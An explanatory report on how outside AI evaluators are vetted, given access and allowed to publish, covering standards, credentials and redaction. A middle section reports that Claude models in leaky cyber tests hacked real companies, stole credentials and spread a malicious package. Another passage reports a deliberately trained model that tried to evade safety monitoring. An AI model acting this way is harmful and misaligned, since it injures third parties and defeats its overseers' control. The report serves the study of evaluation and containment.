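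Certificates provide some outside evidence. METR has a SOC 2 Type I report, in which an auditor checks whether an organisation's security controls were suitably designed on a particular date. A Type II report is more demanding because it covers whether the controls worked over a period of months. Apollo Research was working towards one in late 2025, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). By default, Apollo gives every new project its highest level of secrecy, and staff must justify lowering it.

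These precautions don't prevent every breach. METR's *Updates* disclosed two security incidents in August 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave them access to public models through METR's account. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* reports that over three weeks they used about $600,000 worth of credits, which a developer had given METR for free. In the other, attackers probed METR's public systems. METR found no evidence that the attackers had reached sensitive information in either case. A developer might reasonably worry that the theft went on for three weeks, but would also see that METR admits its failures.

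Secrecy rules that reassure developers can leave the public less well informed. METR tells staff to use only public information when they comment on AI companies. Outside official communications, staff are also told to avoid sweeping remarks, such as saying that no company's models can yet do a certain task. Without such a rule, an offhand comment could reveal what an unreleased model can do. But when an evaluator hasn't criticised a company, outsiders can't tell whether the evaluator's staff found nothing wrong or are keeping quiet.

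### Rules about shares, payments and future jobs

Conflict-of-interest rules are mainly for the public's benefit. Apollo Research removes anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluations of that company. It charges developers a market rate but refuses any payment that depends on the result. It also refuses grants and investments from companies it evaluates or expects to evaluate. METR, which takes no money from developers, promises to disclose in its assessments any conflicts it can't remove, according to its website.

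Anthropic's ban on evaluators holding equity covers only the company they are evaluating. Suppose an evaluator used to work at OpenAI and still has $1 million in its shares. A rule like Anthropic's would stop her from evaluating OpenAI, where a damaging report that cut the share price by 5% would cost her $50,000. It would still let her evaluate Anthropic, even though a damaging report might help OpenAI and make her richer.

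The European Union uses a broader rule for the scientific panel that advises on its AI Act. The European Commission's (2025) call for applicants required experts to be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, both when they applied and throughout their term. This rule covers shares in a rival of the developer being assessed, but it also excludes more people with recent experience. A private evaluator could get some of the same benefit by requiring staff to disclose holdings in any developer and keeping anyone with large holdings off all company assessments.

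Conflicts of interest over future jobs are harder to police because an evaluator can hope to be hired by a developer without owning or signing anything. An evaluation group could impose a cooling-off period and also publish where its former evaluators go, so that readers could see whether they regularly join the companies it assesses.

### AEF-1: minimum conditions for an evaluation

AEF-1 is a standard that attempts to define when an outside evaluation counts as independent, and evaluators largely wrote it for their own working conditions. The AI Evaluator Forum published the first version on 4 December 2025. Besides METR and Transluce, the forum's founding members include SecureBio, AVERI and the research organisation RAND, according to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), and the European AI Office has endorsed the standard's main provisions. The lead author, Conrad Stosz of Transluce,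 was previously head of policy at the American AI Safety Institute, according to Fathom's *Congressional Briefing*.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises the requirements for independent evaluation. The evaluator needs at least enough technical access to ask the model any question they like, and ideally enough to examine its internal workings. An evaluator who can only send the developer a fixed list of prompts can't follow up a strange answer.

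Evaluators also need enough computing power to explore and to repeat tests, because good elicitation takes many attempts.

The third condition is enough time for a thorough assessment. Kalkar and colleagues cite AEF-1 on the problem of "razor-thin" deadlines. Apollo's three days with GPT-6 Astra would be too short even for AISI's lightest automated tests. Three days might still be enough to answer one narrow question, so whether a deadline is acceptable depends on the claims in the report.

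The fourth condition, analytic autonomy, is that evaluators decide what to examine, which methods to use and how to present the results. A developer that removed cyber attacks from the scope after seeing early results would breach this condition, even if it let the evaluator publish everything else.

The last condition is that evaluators are open about their methods, so that readers can judge the findings themselves, as they could with METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol.

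Most of these conditions require something from the developer, so a public commitment to AEF-1 would be a useful sign that a company is prepared to give evaluators reasonable terms. It would be weaker evidence that the evaluators are competent, because an incompetent team could have enough time, full access and the freedom to design its own tests, and still choose the wrong ones.

Adan and colleagues make a different criticism, that AEF-1 presupposes an evaluator who already has enough access to be worth assessing and covers one evaluation at a time. They want to know whether evaluators can also run and repeat tests themselves, and keep doing so over the years. Kenya's AI Safety Institute took part in an international test of AI agents in 2025. Its staff wrote tasks about fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, but Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise, and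 there is no record of Kenya running a model. The Kenyan researchers are credited as co-authors, but the report doesn't show whether they could have repeated the test alone.

### The test environments that weren't sealed

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during cyber tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says the company reviewed 141,006 test runs after OpenAI reported the break-in at Hugging Face, and found six in which Claude had attacked real targets. All six involved a test environment belonging to Irregular, the cyber testing company.

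The tests were capture-the-flag exercises. The prompt told Claude that everything was a simulation and that it had no internet access, but the machines were online because of what Anthropic calls a "misunderstanding" between the two companies.

In four of the runs, the fictional company Claude was supposed to attack shared its name with a real website. Claude broke into the real company, took passwords and other credentials, and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In another run, Claude uploaded a malicious software package to a public library that programmers use. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials stolen from that system to get further into the company's systems. In the last run, a model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then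 stopped after identifying the target as real.

The earliest incident was in April, but neither Anthropic nor Irregular noticed until late July. The two victims that Anthropic reached hadn't noticed either. Anthropic says it and Irregular could have checked every route to the internet before starting the tests, watched them as they ran, and reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly.

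None of this requires rare research talent. Irregular had plenty of money and expertise in cyber attacks, but neither showed that it could keep a model contained. Ordinary security checks might not have revealed the problem either. A SOC 2 report mostly helps a client judge whether an organisation protects its systems and data from intruders, but the danger in these tests was that a model could get out of the system.

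Reading a sample of transcripts would probably have missed it too. A random sample of 300 of the 141,006 would have had only about a 1.3% chance of including any of the six. In a follow-up a month later, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admitted that its security work had overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". It had watched some high-risk tests live, but for the rest it generally ran automated reviews of a sample afterwards.

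This is one party's account of a shared failure. Anthropic says it is approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible, and Irregular has been conducting its own investigation. Willison (2026) quotes a news report that Irregular also ran the test in which Google's Gemini hacked three companies in May, and was involved in similar incidents disclosed by OpenAI and Meta. Irregular's repeated involvement looks bad, but it may partly reflect how many tests the company runs. Nobody has published how many tests each evaluator runs, so their failure rates can't be compared. AISI also lost control of agents during a cyber test that summer.

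Anthropic paused external cyber tests of its unreleased models and now asks evaluators who use models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a list of practices. By default, tests should run in a sealed environment, and the evaluator should check the seal before each evaluation. Before the real test, the evaluator should have the model try to escape under close human supervision, and should also confirm that the task can be solved, because agents given an impossible task often look for a way around it. Prompts should tell the model that it *should not* use the internet, not that it *cannot*. An automatic monitor should end any run that breaks the rules.

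These are sensible precautions, and smaller groups could adopt many of them cheaply. But a developer that writes the safety rules for its own evaluators can also decide which evaluators have failed to meet them, and could use that power to exclude a critic. Developers would have less opportunity to do this if AISI or an accreditation body maintained the rules.

### Four ways to certify an evaluator

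As Desai complained in Fortune in November 2026, the White House Accord doesn't specify who is qualified to carry out its outside assessments, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. She wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of their commercial relationships, and an independent check on their work.

As the article discloses, her firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI assessments, so it would probably gain customers if accreditation became compulsory. Her complaint is still correct. She also acknowledges that neither auditing experience nor technical skill alone qualifies someone to assess every part of an AI system, and the point about auditing doesn't especially help her firm.

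State designation is the furthest along of the possible remedies. To choose IVOs well under SB 813, California needs a way to recognise expertise, but Kalkar and colleagues note that many of the American bills say there are no accepted standards for judging evaluators. The bills draw instead on existing state, federal and international guidance.

The EU's code of practice already calls for external evaluators. In June 2026, the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to a workshop on what qualifications and independence the EU should expect of them. Officials chose participants partly for their experience of high-quality evaluations, so people who may later have to meet the requirements helped shape them. There may be no better source of advice, but officials also need to hear from people who rely on evaluators' reports.

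Under accreditation, a separate body checks that an assessor is competent and impartial. Dubai's international financial centre has one of the more developed schemes. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that its arrangements for third-party certification were the most explicit among the places studied and grew out of the data protection commissioner's existing powers. Across all the jurisdictions studied, 90 of 136 provisions on evaluation allowed companies to assess themselves and only 30 allowed for an independent third party, with some offering a choice.

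Borrowing accreditation from data protection or finance saves time because the bodies and procedures already exist. But an assessor accredited this way may have proved its competence in something other than AI safety evaluation. Only two documents in the sample mentioned uplift studies, and an accredited firm might never have run one.

**Individual certification** would apply to people instead of firms, as with accountants and doctors. ForHumanity, a nonprofit, writes audit criteria for AI and trains auditors to use them. Much of the demand for such people comes from outside the frontier developers. ForHumanity's *Guidance on Supporting AAA System Procurement* (2026), for example, is for organisations that buy AI systems, and it says most organisations acquire AI this way. Evaluators would keep their certificates when they changed jobs, and the threat of losing certification might give them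 a reason to resist an employer who wanted a softer report. But a written exam is better at testing whether someone knows the rules than whether they can spot a broken test. METR's two-day trial for job applicants is probably closer to what the work demands.

Blind proficiency testing would measure an evaluator's performance directly. In forensic science, a laboratory can give its examiners a made-up case and compare their answer with the correct one. The case is made to look like ordinary work because examiners might take more care than usual if they knew it was a test.

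An accreditation body could do something similar by giving an evaluator a model with a known fault. Suitable models are starting to appear. For its August follow-up, Anthropic deliberately trained one on 80 sets of tasks on which models had cheated or could cheat. That model was willing to attack simulated companies and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring. The version from before this training behaved much better in the cyber simulations. An evaluator could receive both versions without being told which was which. If it received only the faulty one, it could get full marks by calling every model dangerous.

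Running enough of these tests would take a long time. Suppose a team must get at least eight of ten cases right to pass. A team that is right 80% of the time would still fail about one time in three by chance, and one that is right only half the time would pass about one time in 18. More cases would distinguish the two teams more reliably, but if each case took one to two weeks, even ten would occupy a team for 10 to 20 weeks. Short exercises with old transcripts would be quicker, though they would cover less of the job.

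Such a test would also be hard to keep secret from embedded evaluators, who can read a company's internal records and talk to its staff. And if developers supplied all the faulty models, they would control the test given to the people who judge them. Containment would be easier to test. An examiner could leave one route to the internet open in a harmless practice environment and see whether the evaluator found it before starting work.

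### Could credentials do harm if they come too early?

The main objection to formal credentials is that nobody yet knows enough to design good ones. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) notes that experts developed most AI risk management standards for narrower systems, and that fast technical change has left little stable scientific agreement about frontier models. If regulators can't agree on what makes a good test, they may check only that an evaluator has written policies and filled in the right forms, and an evaluator could then pass with a well-documented method that no longer works.

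Even a good credential may go out of date quickly, because evaluators' skills can become outdated. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* makes a similar point about AI systems, arguing that they need repeated evaluation because they change with each update and can answer the same question differently.

Credentials could also keep newcomers out. A three-year experience requirement would have excluded Apollo when AISI hired it to build tests for deception. Compliance costs are harder on small groups. If a credential cost $150,000 in fees and staff time, that would have been about 1% of METR's 2024 income, but 15% for a group with an income of $1 million.

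Requiring experience with frontier models would give developers even more influence over who qualifies, since they decide who gets access to unreleased models. It would also make the field harder to enter for people outside a few rich countries. In the 12 African evaluation projects that Adan and colleagues studied, groups that designed tests but didn't control the computing power, funding or model access they needed were at most partly independent. They propose giving such groups more control over resources, which a stricter entry requirement wouldn't do.

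However, the July incidents are a good argument for at least one checklist. A rule that evaluators must confirm a test environment is sealed before they start would probably have prevented all three, without requiring agreement on how to measure a model's abilities. Rules on disclosing shareholdings don't depend on unsettled science either. The objection is much stronger against credentials that prescribe particular methods or demand years of experience.

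The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), whose ten members include the UK, the US, the EU and Kenya, published best practices for third-party evaluators in July 2026. Because these are guidance and not licensing rules, evaluators can try a better method without risking a licence, but careless evaluators can ignore them. Guidance is also easier to change. Anthropic's instruction to tell models what they should not do, instead of what they can't, came from incidents it had discovered only weeks earlier, so a regulator that had written its rules in June would have needed to revise them by September.

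Regulators could reduce the harm by making each approval expire after, say, two years. They could also give newcomers provisional approval to work alongside an established team. That team would be helping to train a future competitor, so someone else should decide whether the newcomer passes.

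## What can evaluators see and publish once a developer lets them in?

Even skilled evaluators can examine and publish only what a developer allows. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI gave outsiders a much closer look at their work but kept a good deal of control over what the outsiders could make public.

### What each level of access can answer

Charnock and colleagues divide what an evaluator might need into infrastructure, staff and documents. Infrastructure includes internal models, training environments and monitoring systems. Staff can give interviews and demonstrations, or let evaluators into their meetings and messaging channels. Documents include incident reports and logs of what AI agents have done. Most outside testers have had only an API, which lets their own software send prompts to a model and receive its answers.

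| Level of access | What the evaluator gets | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Public use | The released product, with its safeguards on | What can an ordinary user get the model to do? |
| Pre-release testing | An API connection to an unreleased version, sometimes with fewer safeguards | What can the model do at a minimum? |
| Testing plus company data | The same, with internal test scores and answers from staff | How does the model compare with others the evaluator can't test? |
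| Document review | A confidential safety report | Does the company's conclusion follow from its evidence? |
| Limited on-site access | Selected internal models, tests and records | Does a particular safety practice work? |
| Employee-like access | What staff doing similar work can see | What is going on inside the company, including problems nobody thought to ask about? |

Testing the public product requires no special permission. Testers have signed no confidentiality agreement, so they can usually publish everything they find. Other people can also repeat their work. But they start after release, when the model may already be doing harm. They also never see models that a company uses only in-house, which Charnock and colleagues consider a high priority.

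Pre-release testing solves the timing problem, but it has become less informative as models have improved. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had tested could solve, and METR couldn't set an upper limit on its ability without writing harder tasks. Drawing also on past trends and a small amount of information from Anthropic, METR still judged that the model probably couldn't fully automate research projects lasting several weeks.

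By September, company data had become the main evidence. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied primarily on scores Anthropic supplied for 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, and an interview with a staff member. It also had ten business days of API access, with the model's reasoning visible, to run a few tests of its own. Anthropic's data gave METR far more evidence than it could have produced itself. But ten days was probably too short to repeat more than a fraction of the benchmarks, so METR depended mainly on Anthropic's account.

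A reviewer who reads a confidential document may understand the company's reasoning better than a tester with API access, but be unable to check any of the results. Reading the document can still be enough to find a weak argument, as METR (2026) did in May when it reviewed an earlier Anthropic report.

Working on site lets an evaluator follow up a surprising finding by asking the person responsible or looking in another system. It can also be safer for the developer because, as Charnock and colleagues point out, sensitive material can stay under the company's physical security instead of being sent to outsiders. Evaluators may see trade secrets by accident, and suggested remedies include supervising them and keeping them away from unrelated work. But evaluators who are restricted to approved staff are less likely to hear about a problem that nobody put on the agenda.

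"Employee-like" is a vague standard, since a company's accountants and its senior researchers see very different things. Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators should see as much as internal staff who do similar risk assessments, or as much as senior alignment researchers. The developer should grant any further request unless it has a specific reason to refuse, which it should share with the evaluator. Outside reviewers with on-site access have already found weaknesses in how Anthropic and OpenAI monitor their own AI agents.

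### Short deadlines, shared connections and hidden restrictions

Evaluators often get less from their access than the terms suggest. Testers told Axios in July 2026 that they had days instead of weeks for testing, shared connections that limited how fast they could send requests, and faced rising computing costs.

These limits compound. An evaluator that wants ten attempts at each of 100 tasks needs 1,000 runs. If the connection supports 20 runs at a time and each run takes eight hours, the evaluator can finish 60 a day and needs nearly 17 days for the full set. In three days it can finish 180 runs, or fewer than two per task. If it shares the connection equally with another group, it can finish only 90 in that time, so some tasks get no attempt.

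With so few runs, the evaluator may miss rare behaviour. If a model does something dangerous once in every 100 runs, the evaluator has an 84% chance of seeing it at least once in 180 runs, but only 60% in 90. At $100 a run, the full set would cost $100,000, and longer tasks generally cost more. An evaluator on a tight budget might drop the longest tasks first, though they reveal the most about the strongest models.

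A developer can impose these limits without meaning to obstruct anyone, for example because it finished the model shortly before launch and needs the same chips for customers. The evaluator's report should still give the number of runs as well as the result, because "we saw no dangerous behaviour" is much weaker evidence after 90 runs than after 1,000.

Restrictions that testers don't know about are harder to allow for. In June 2026, critics complained that undisclosed restrictions on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 made outside tests hard to interpret. Suppose a model can solve 60 of 100 biology tasks, but a hidden restriction makes it give poor answers on half of those 60. The tester records a score of 30 and may conclude that the model lacks the knowledge. An attacker who found a way around the restriction would get good answers on all 60.

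A visible refusal causes less confusion than a quiet restriction, because evaluators can count refusals separately from wrong answers. If a developer has a good reason to restrict a model quietly, it could tell evaluators which subjects the restriction covers without explaining how to defeat it. For a capability test, it could also provide a version without the restriction. Otherwise, evaluators may measure a mixture of the model's ability and the developer's safeguards, with no way to separate them.

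### METR's work inside Anthropic

For its published assessment of Anthropic, METR studied the company's internal data from 12 August to 29 October, starting two months before the October announcement. Six METR employees now have desks and company equipment at Anthropic, but Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the assessment at the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. Over eleven weeks, that comes to about 28 person-weeks, or roughly a quarter of what Apollo's project at OpenAI will use.

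METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and, if so, how much of the acceleration came from AI. It held about 15 interviews and examined benchmark scores, the computing power used in training, staff numbers and staff use of AI. It used the free model access Anthropic provided mostly to analyse the data.

METR kept control of its methods and conclusions, while Anthropic could decline individual requests. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the access exceeded METR's expectations, but that METR neither requested nor received the chance to try unreleased models as part of the assessment. It had separately tested an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 through an API in September. The team could see records that no ordinary tester sees, but it lacked the daily experience of using the newest models that many Anthropic employees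 had.

Anthropic also withdrew one part of the work before METR had reached any conclusion. METR had been checking how the company divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. This gap is significant because such figures would help outsiders judge whether a company that promises to slow down is doing so.

METR disclosed a conflict of interest too. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

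### What METR found

METR published two reports on 5 November. In the main one, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A well-specified task has a clear goal that software or another model can grade. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times, and the team wasn't unanimous.

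The published part of the case relies largely on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that since October 2025 this score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. Its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though it considered this very uncertain.

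METR also found no shortage of computing power or data holding back Anthropic's progress, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). AI couldn't yet make major contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, but Anthropic's researchers described early signs that it might soon.

The second report better shows why private access matters. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that a private version of the report gave a central estimate just below two. In that version, Anthropic considered this estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but thought it plausible that the company's overall speed-up exceeded a factor of two. Using figures in the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's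 leading indicators implied a speed-up by a factor of 1.97.

The public wording, "not yet by a factor of 2", was consistent with that indicator's figure of 1.97, but a reader could reasonably have taken it to mean 1.3 or 1.5. METR could say that the public report understated the acceleration only because it had seen the private figures.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The difference could affect how Anthropic applies its own safety rules.

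### What a reader can and can't check

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from both reports. METR said Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative from the main report. METR could still publish its broad conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had used its redaction right, and say whether any finding depended heavily on the missing material. The report includes a table of the important evidence METR could and couldn't discuss.

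A reader can check whether the published numbers fit together. At 1.9 times its earlier rate of progress, the company would make about two years' worth of progress at the old rate in one year, as METR says. The reader can also see how much the result depends on METR's choices. Different assumptions about the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. The confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only uncertainty in each model's score, so it makes the estimate look more precise than it is.

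Comparison with other companies provides another check. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do. Readers can weigh these explanations using public information about the other companies' models.

Outsiders can't repeat the main calculation, though, because it includes unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that these models make a large difference. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) He writes that someone looking only at public models could argue that Anthropic made a single jump with Mythos and otherwise progressed at its usual rate, but he thinks that argument fails once the internal models are included. Outsiders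 therefore have to take on trust the scores that matter most for judging whether Anthropic's progress has sped up.

The claim about bottlenecks is even harder to assess because, as Mowshowitz notes, Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it. A reader who thinks METR overlooked a bottleneck has almost nothing to examine. The claim matters a great deal for forecasts, because progress would soon slow down again if chips or data were about to run short.

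METR also says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. If an evaluator reports a simple fact, such as whether a monitoring system was switched on, readers mainly have to trust that the evaluator is honest. Here they also have to trust METR's judgement on a question that divides experts. METR acknowledged that this was far from ideal.

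Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. His agreement is some reassurance that METR didn't badly misunderstand the data, but it isn't independent confirmation. The finding that Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast also didn't obviously hurt the company. Anthropic was preparing to go public, and investors may welcome faster progress, however worrying it is for safety.

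### Who controls the text

The terms of publication caused friction before any of these reports appeared. On 13 October, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) described a Reuters report that Anthropic and OpenAI, worried about trade secrets, had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Two days later Anthropic announced that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments, but this left open how much of the evidence would be redacted.

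Developers have used several kinds of control, and they affect readers differently:

| Work | Developer's power over the text | What the evaluator disclosed or may disclose |
|---|---|---|
| METR's test of Mythos 5.2, published in November | Anthropic could review and edit METR's draft, and METR approved the final version | That Anthropic could edit it |
| METR's review of Anthropic's misalignment report, October | Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part | That Anthropic had a veto and made no redactions |
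| METR's assessment of acceleration at Anthropic, November | Anthropic could redact anything non-public | Whether Anthropic redacted anything and whether it affected the findings |
| Transluce's pilot at OpenAI, from December | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results for internal-only models | Whether the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions |

When a developer can edit an evaluator's summary, readers can't be sure whose words they are reading. For Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) drafted a summary for Anthropic's system card, Anthropic had the chance to edit it, and METR approved the result. METR could have refused to approve a misleading version, but readers can't see what changed between drafts. The summary was also out of date by the time it appeared. METR had made its observations on 23 September, and when it published them on 9 November, it directed readers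 to a newer assessment that drew on much more internal information.

A company that can veto reviews can distort the public record without changing a word of them. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under terms that predated the October announcement. They read only Anthropic's internal report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have blocked the review, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions. That is good evidence about this review, but not about reviews that a company might block. If a company vetoed one review in five, the public would see only the other four.

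Redaction is better for readers than a veto because the conclusion is still published and the evaluator can say that something is missing. However, the November assessment shows how much a company can remove while leaving the conclusion intact.

### OpenAI's narrower terms

OpenAI's agreements give evaluators more defined tasks. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. For six weeks, its staff will be able to use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read the models' unedited reasoning. The staff will also see selected alignment tests, many transcripts of earlier runs, and documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe.

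OpenAI decides whether to grant any further requests. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It will also describe its working conditions using the AEF-1 standard. These disclosures would help readers tell whether an evaluator looked for a problem and found nothing or was unable to look.

Transluce employees who take part also need OpenAI's approval. OpenAI can screen them for security or confidentiality problems and for conflicts of interest. Those are reasonable grounds, but a developer could use them to keep out someone whose questions it dislikes. It would therefore help if evaluators published how many people a developer rejected.

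The ban on publishing results for internal-only models is the most serious restriction. Suppose Transluce found that OpenAI's tests reliably detected deception in released models but missed it in a newer internal one. Transluce could publish the first finding but not the second. It could say that the restrictions had affected its conclusions, but readers might not learn whether the full results were better or worse than the published ones.

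Anthropic allowed more in this respect. METR's November assessment discussed unreleased models under code names, including "Model 3 Early", which METR identified four days later as the version of Mythos 5.2 it had tested. But Transluce will be able to experiment with an internal OpenAI model as part of its on-site work, which METR didn't do in its assessment of Anthropic.

OpenAI's arrangement has one protection that other developers could copy. Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people outside OpenAI's management will know what the public version leaves out. Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions to the company's executives and then to the committee, or go directly to the committee if that isn't enough. The committee's members still belong to the wider organisation, and Transluce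 doesn't say that they must act on what they read or tell anyone else.

Apollo will also work under what it calls "scoped rules of access", but with more time and people than Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four questions Apollo will examine about OpenAI's models trying to undermine the company's control of them or their successors: whether training rewards such behaviour, whether tests can bring it out, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo considered the right to publicly explain the limits of its work essential to the agreement.

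### The argument over secrecy

Developers give three main reasons for keeping evidence private. Anthropic says some safety information could help malicious actors, and that some of it, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. It said it made the November redactions because the information could help other AI developers go faster. McCandlish admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them on commercial grounds and because the details might show rivals how to speed up.

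The last reason carries some weight even for people who don't care about Anthropic's profits. If a company has found a way to make AI research twice as fast, publishing the method could intensify the race that Amodei wants to slow. But a company worried about safety would remove many of the same paragraphs as one protecting its lead, so outsiders can't tell from a redaction which motive was behind it.

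Charnock and colleagues also mention the worry that evaluators may uncover improper conduct and expose the company to lawsuits or bad publicity. They suggest agreeing in advance how to handle findings, redactions and legal demands for documents. Unlike the other reasons for secrecy, this one gives the public little cause to accept it, since outside evaluators should be looking for improper conduct.

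Ajeya Cotra of METR makes the fullest case for openness in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), written in a personal capacity some weeks before the November reports. Cotra argues that evaluators can't yet simply "verify" a company's safety claims, because the claims are too vague and the science is too young. Instead, Cotra says, evaluators should act like scientists by forming hypotheses, gathering evidence and publishing as much of it as possible, so that other experts can reach their own conclusions.

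She expects three benefits. Companies would learn enough about one another's safety practices to copy the good ones, which today's reports rarely allow. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from speed, could help set standards. And the public could tell good evaluators from bad ones, which would make it harder for a developer to hire a friendly one.

Cotra wants competitors to learn from published evidence, but Anthropic redacted evidence partly to prevent that. How much these aims conflict depends on the subject. Other companies should copy a better way to catch misbehaving agents, so publishing it makes everyone safer unless it also helps the agents or attackers avoid detection. But the best evidence of how fast a company is improving its models may also be the most useful to a rival. Embedded evaluators could therefore reasonably accept heavier redaction in a report on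 acceleration than in one on monitoring.

Cotra accepts that some secrecy is unavoidable. She points out that the METR and Redwood report on the Hugging Face incident described its methods but didn't include the investigators' prompts or code. Even a heavily redacted report can be useful. Mowshowitz quotes her as saying that, from her reading of the November assessment and Anthropic's policy, the company appeared to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

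Charnock and colleagues propose a compromise in which evaluators would publish detailed reports at least every three months and keep editorial control. The developer would see each report first and have a narrowly defined right to remove sensitive information, but couldn't remove a finding for being unfavourable. The evaluator would say whether any redaction was material to the conclusions. The developer would then publish its own response, setting out which recommendations it planned to adopt.

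METR's November terms meet some of these conditions, since METR controlled its conclusions and could say when redactions mattered. But a right to remove anything non-public isn't narrow, because nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public. A stricter contract could list the categories a developer may redact, such as training methods or security weaknesses, and require a reason for each removal.

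Somebody would then have to decide whether a paragraph belonged in one of those categories. An evaluator lacks the commercial knowledge to judge every case, and the developer has a stake in the answer. A board committee like OpenAI's could settle disputes, or a government body could read the full text. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress should ask to see the complete METR report and endorses a proposal to subpoena Anthropic. Officials could check whether the public version was fair if they had staff who could understand the evidence and keep it secret.

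Redactions could also expire. A training method that gives a company an advantage in October 2026 may be common knowledge a year later, and the evaluator could then publish the redacted pages unless they would still help an attacker. Publication would come too late to influence decisions about the models evaluated, but other researchers could check whether the evaluator had interpreted the evidence correctly.

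## How can dependence on a few developers distort evaluation?

A developer can influence an evaluator well before any redaction, while the evaluator is choosing what to test, deciding how hard to press for a document, or wording an awkward result. The evaluator can usually tell readers when something has been redacted, but this earlier influence isn't visible in the report, and the developer may not even intend it.

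Kalkar and colleagues point out that outside evaluations usually happen because a developer grants access or commissions and pays for the work. Either way, the developer sets the terms. Evaluators have little bargaining power because few companies train frontier models. An evaluator that falls out with one of the Accord's six signatories loses a sixth of the companies it could study, whereas an accountancy firm that falls out with one client has hundreds of others.

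### Staying on a company's good side

Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios in July 2026 that because companies give access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side". He thinks voluntary access also explains the short deadlines and restricted connections that testers complain about. Evaluators who have no right to access a model can't insist on more time to test it.

This pressure can influence testers even if the developer never makes a threat. Suppose a tester finds a few transcripts in which a model may be hiding something. "We found possible signs of deception" and "we found no clear evidence of deception" could both be defensible summaries, but a tester who wants access to the next model has a reason to prefer the second. The same tester might put off a difficult question about security until another visit. A colleague who read the draft would probably see nothing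 wrong with the choice of summary or the postponed question.

Chan didn't describe a case in which a company had shut out a critic. Such a case would be hard to prove, because a company doesn't have to explain why it hasn't invited an evaluator back. The evaluator can only guess whether the reason was its last report, a tight launch schedule or a lack of staff to host visitors.

Reliance on invitations could also make the field more lenient without changing any evaluator's mind. In a hypothetical group of ten evaluators, five are strict, five are lenient, and all report what they honestly think. A developer invites each lenient evaluator back 90% of the time and each strict one 50% of the time. After three rounds, an average of 3.6 lenient evaluators and 0.6 strict ones remain (5 × 0.9³ and 5 × 0.5³), so about six in seven reports come from lenient evaluators.

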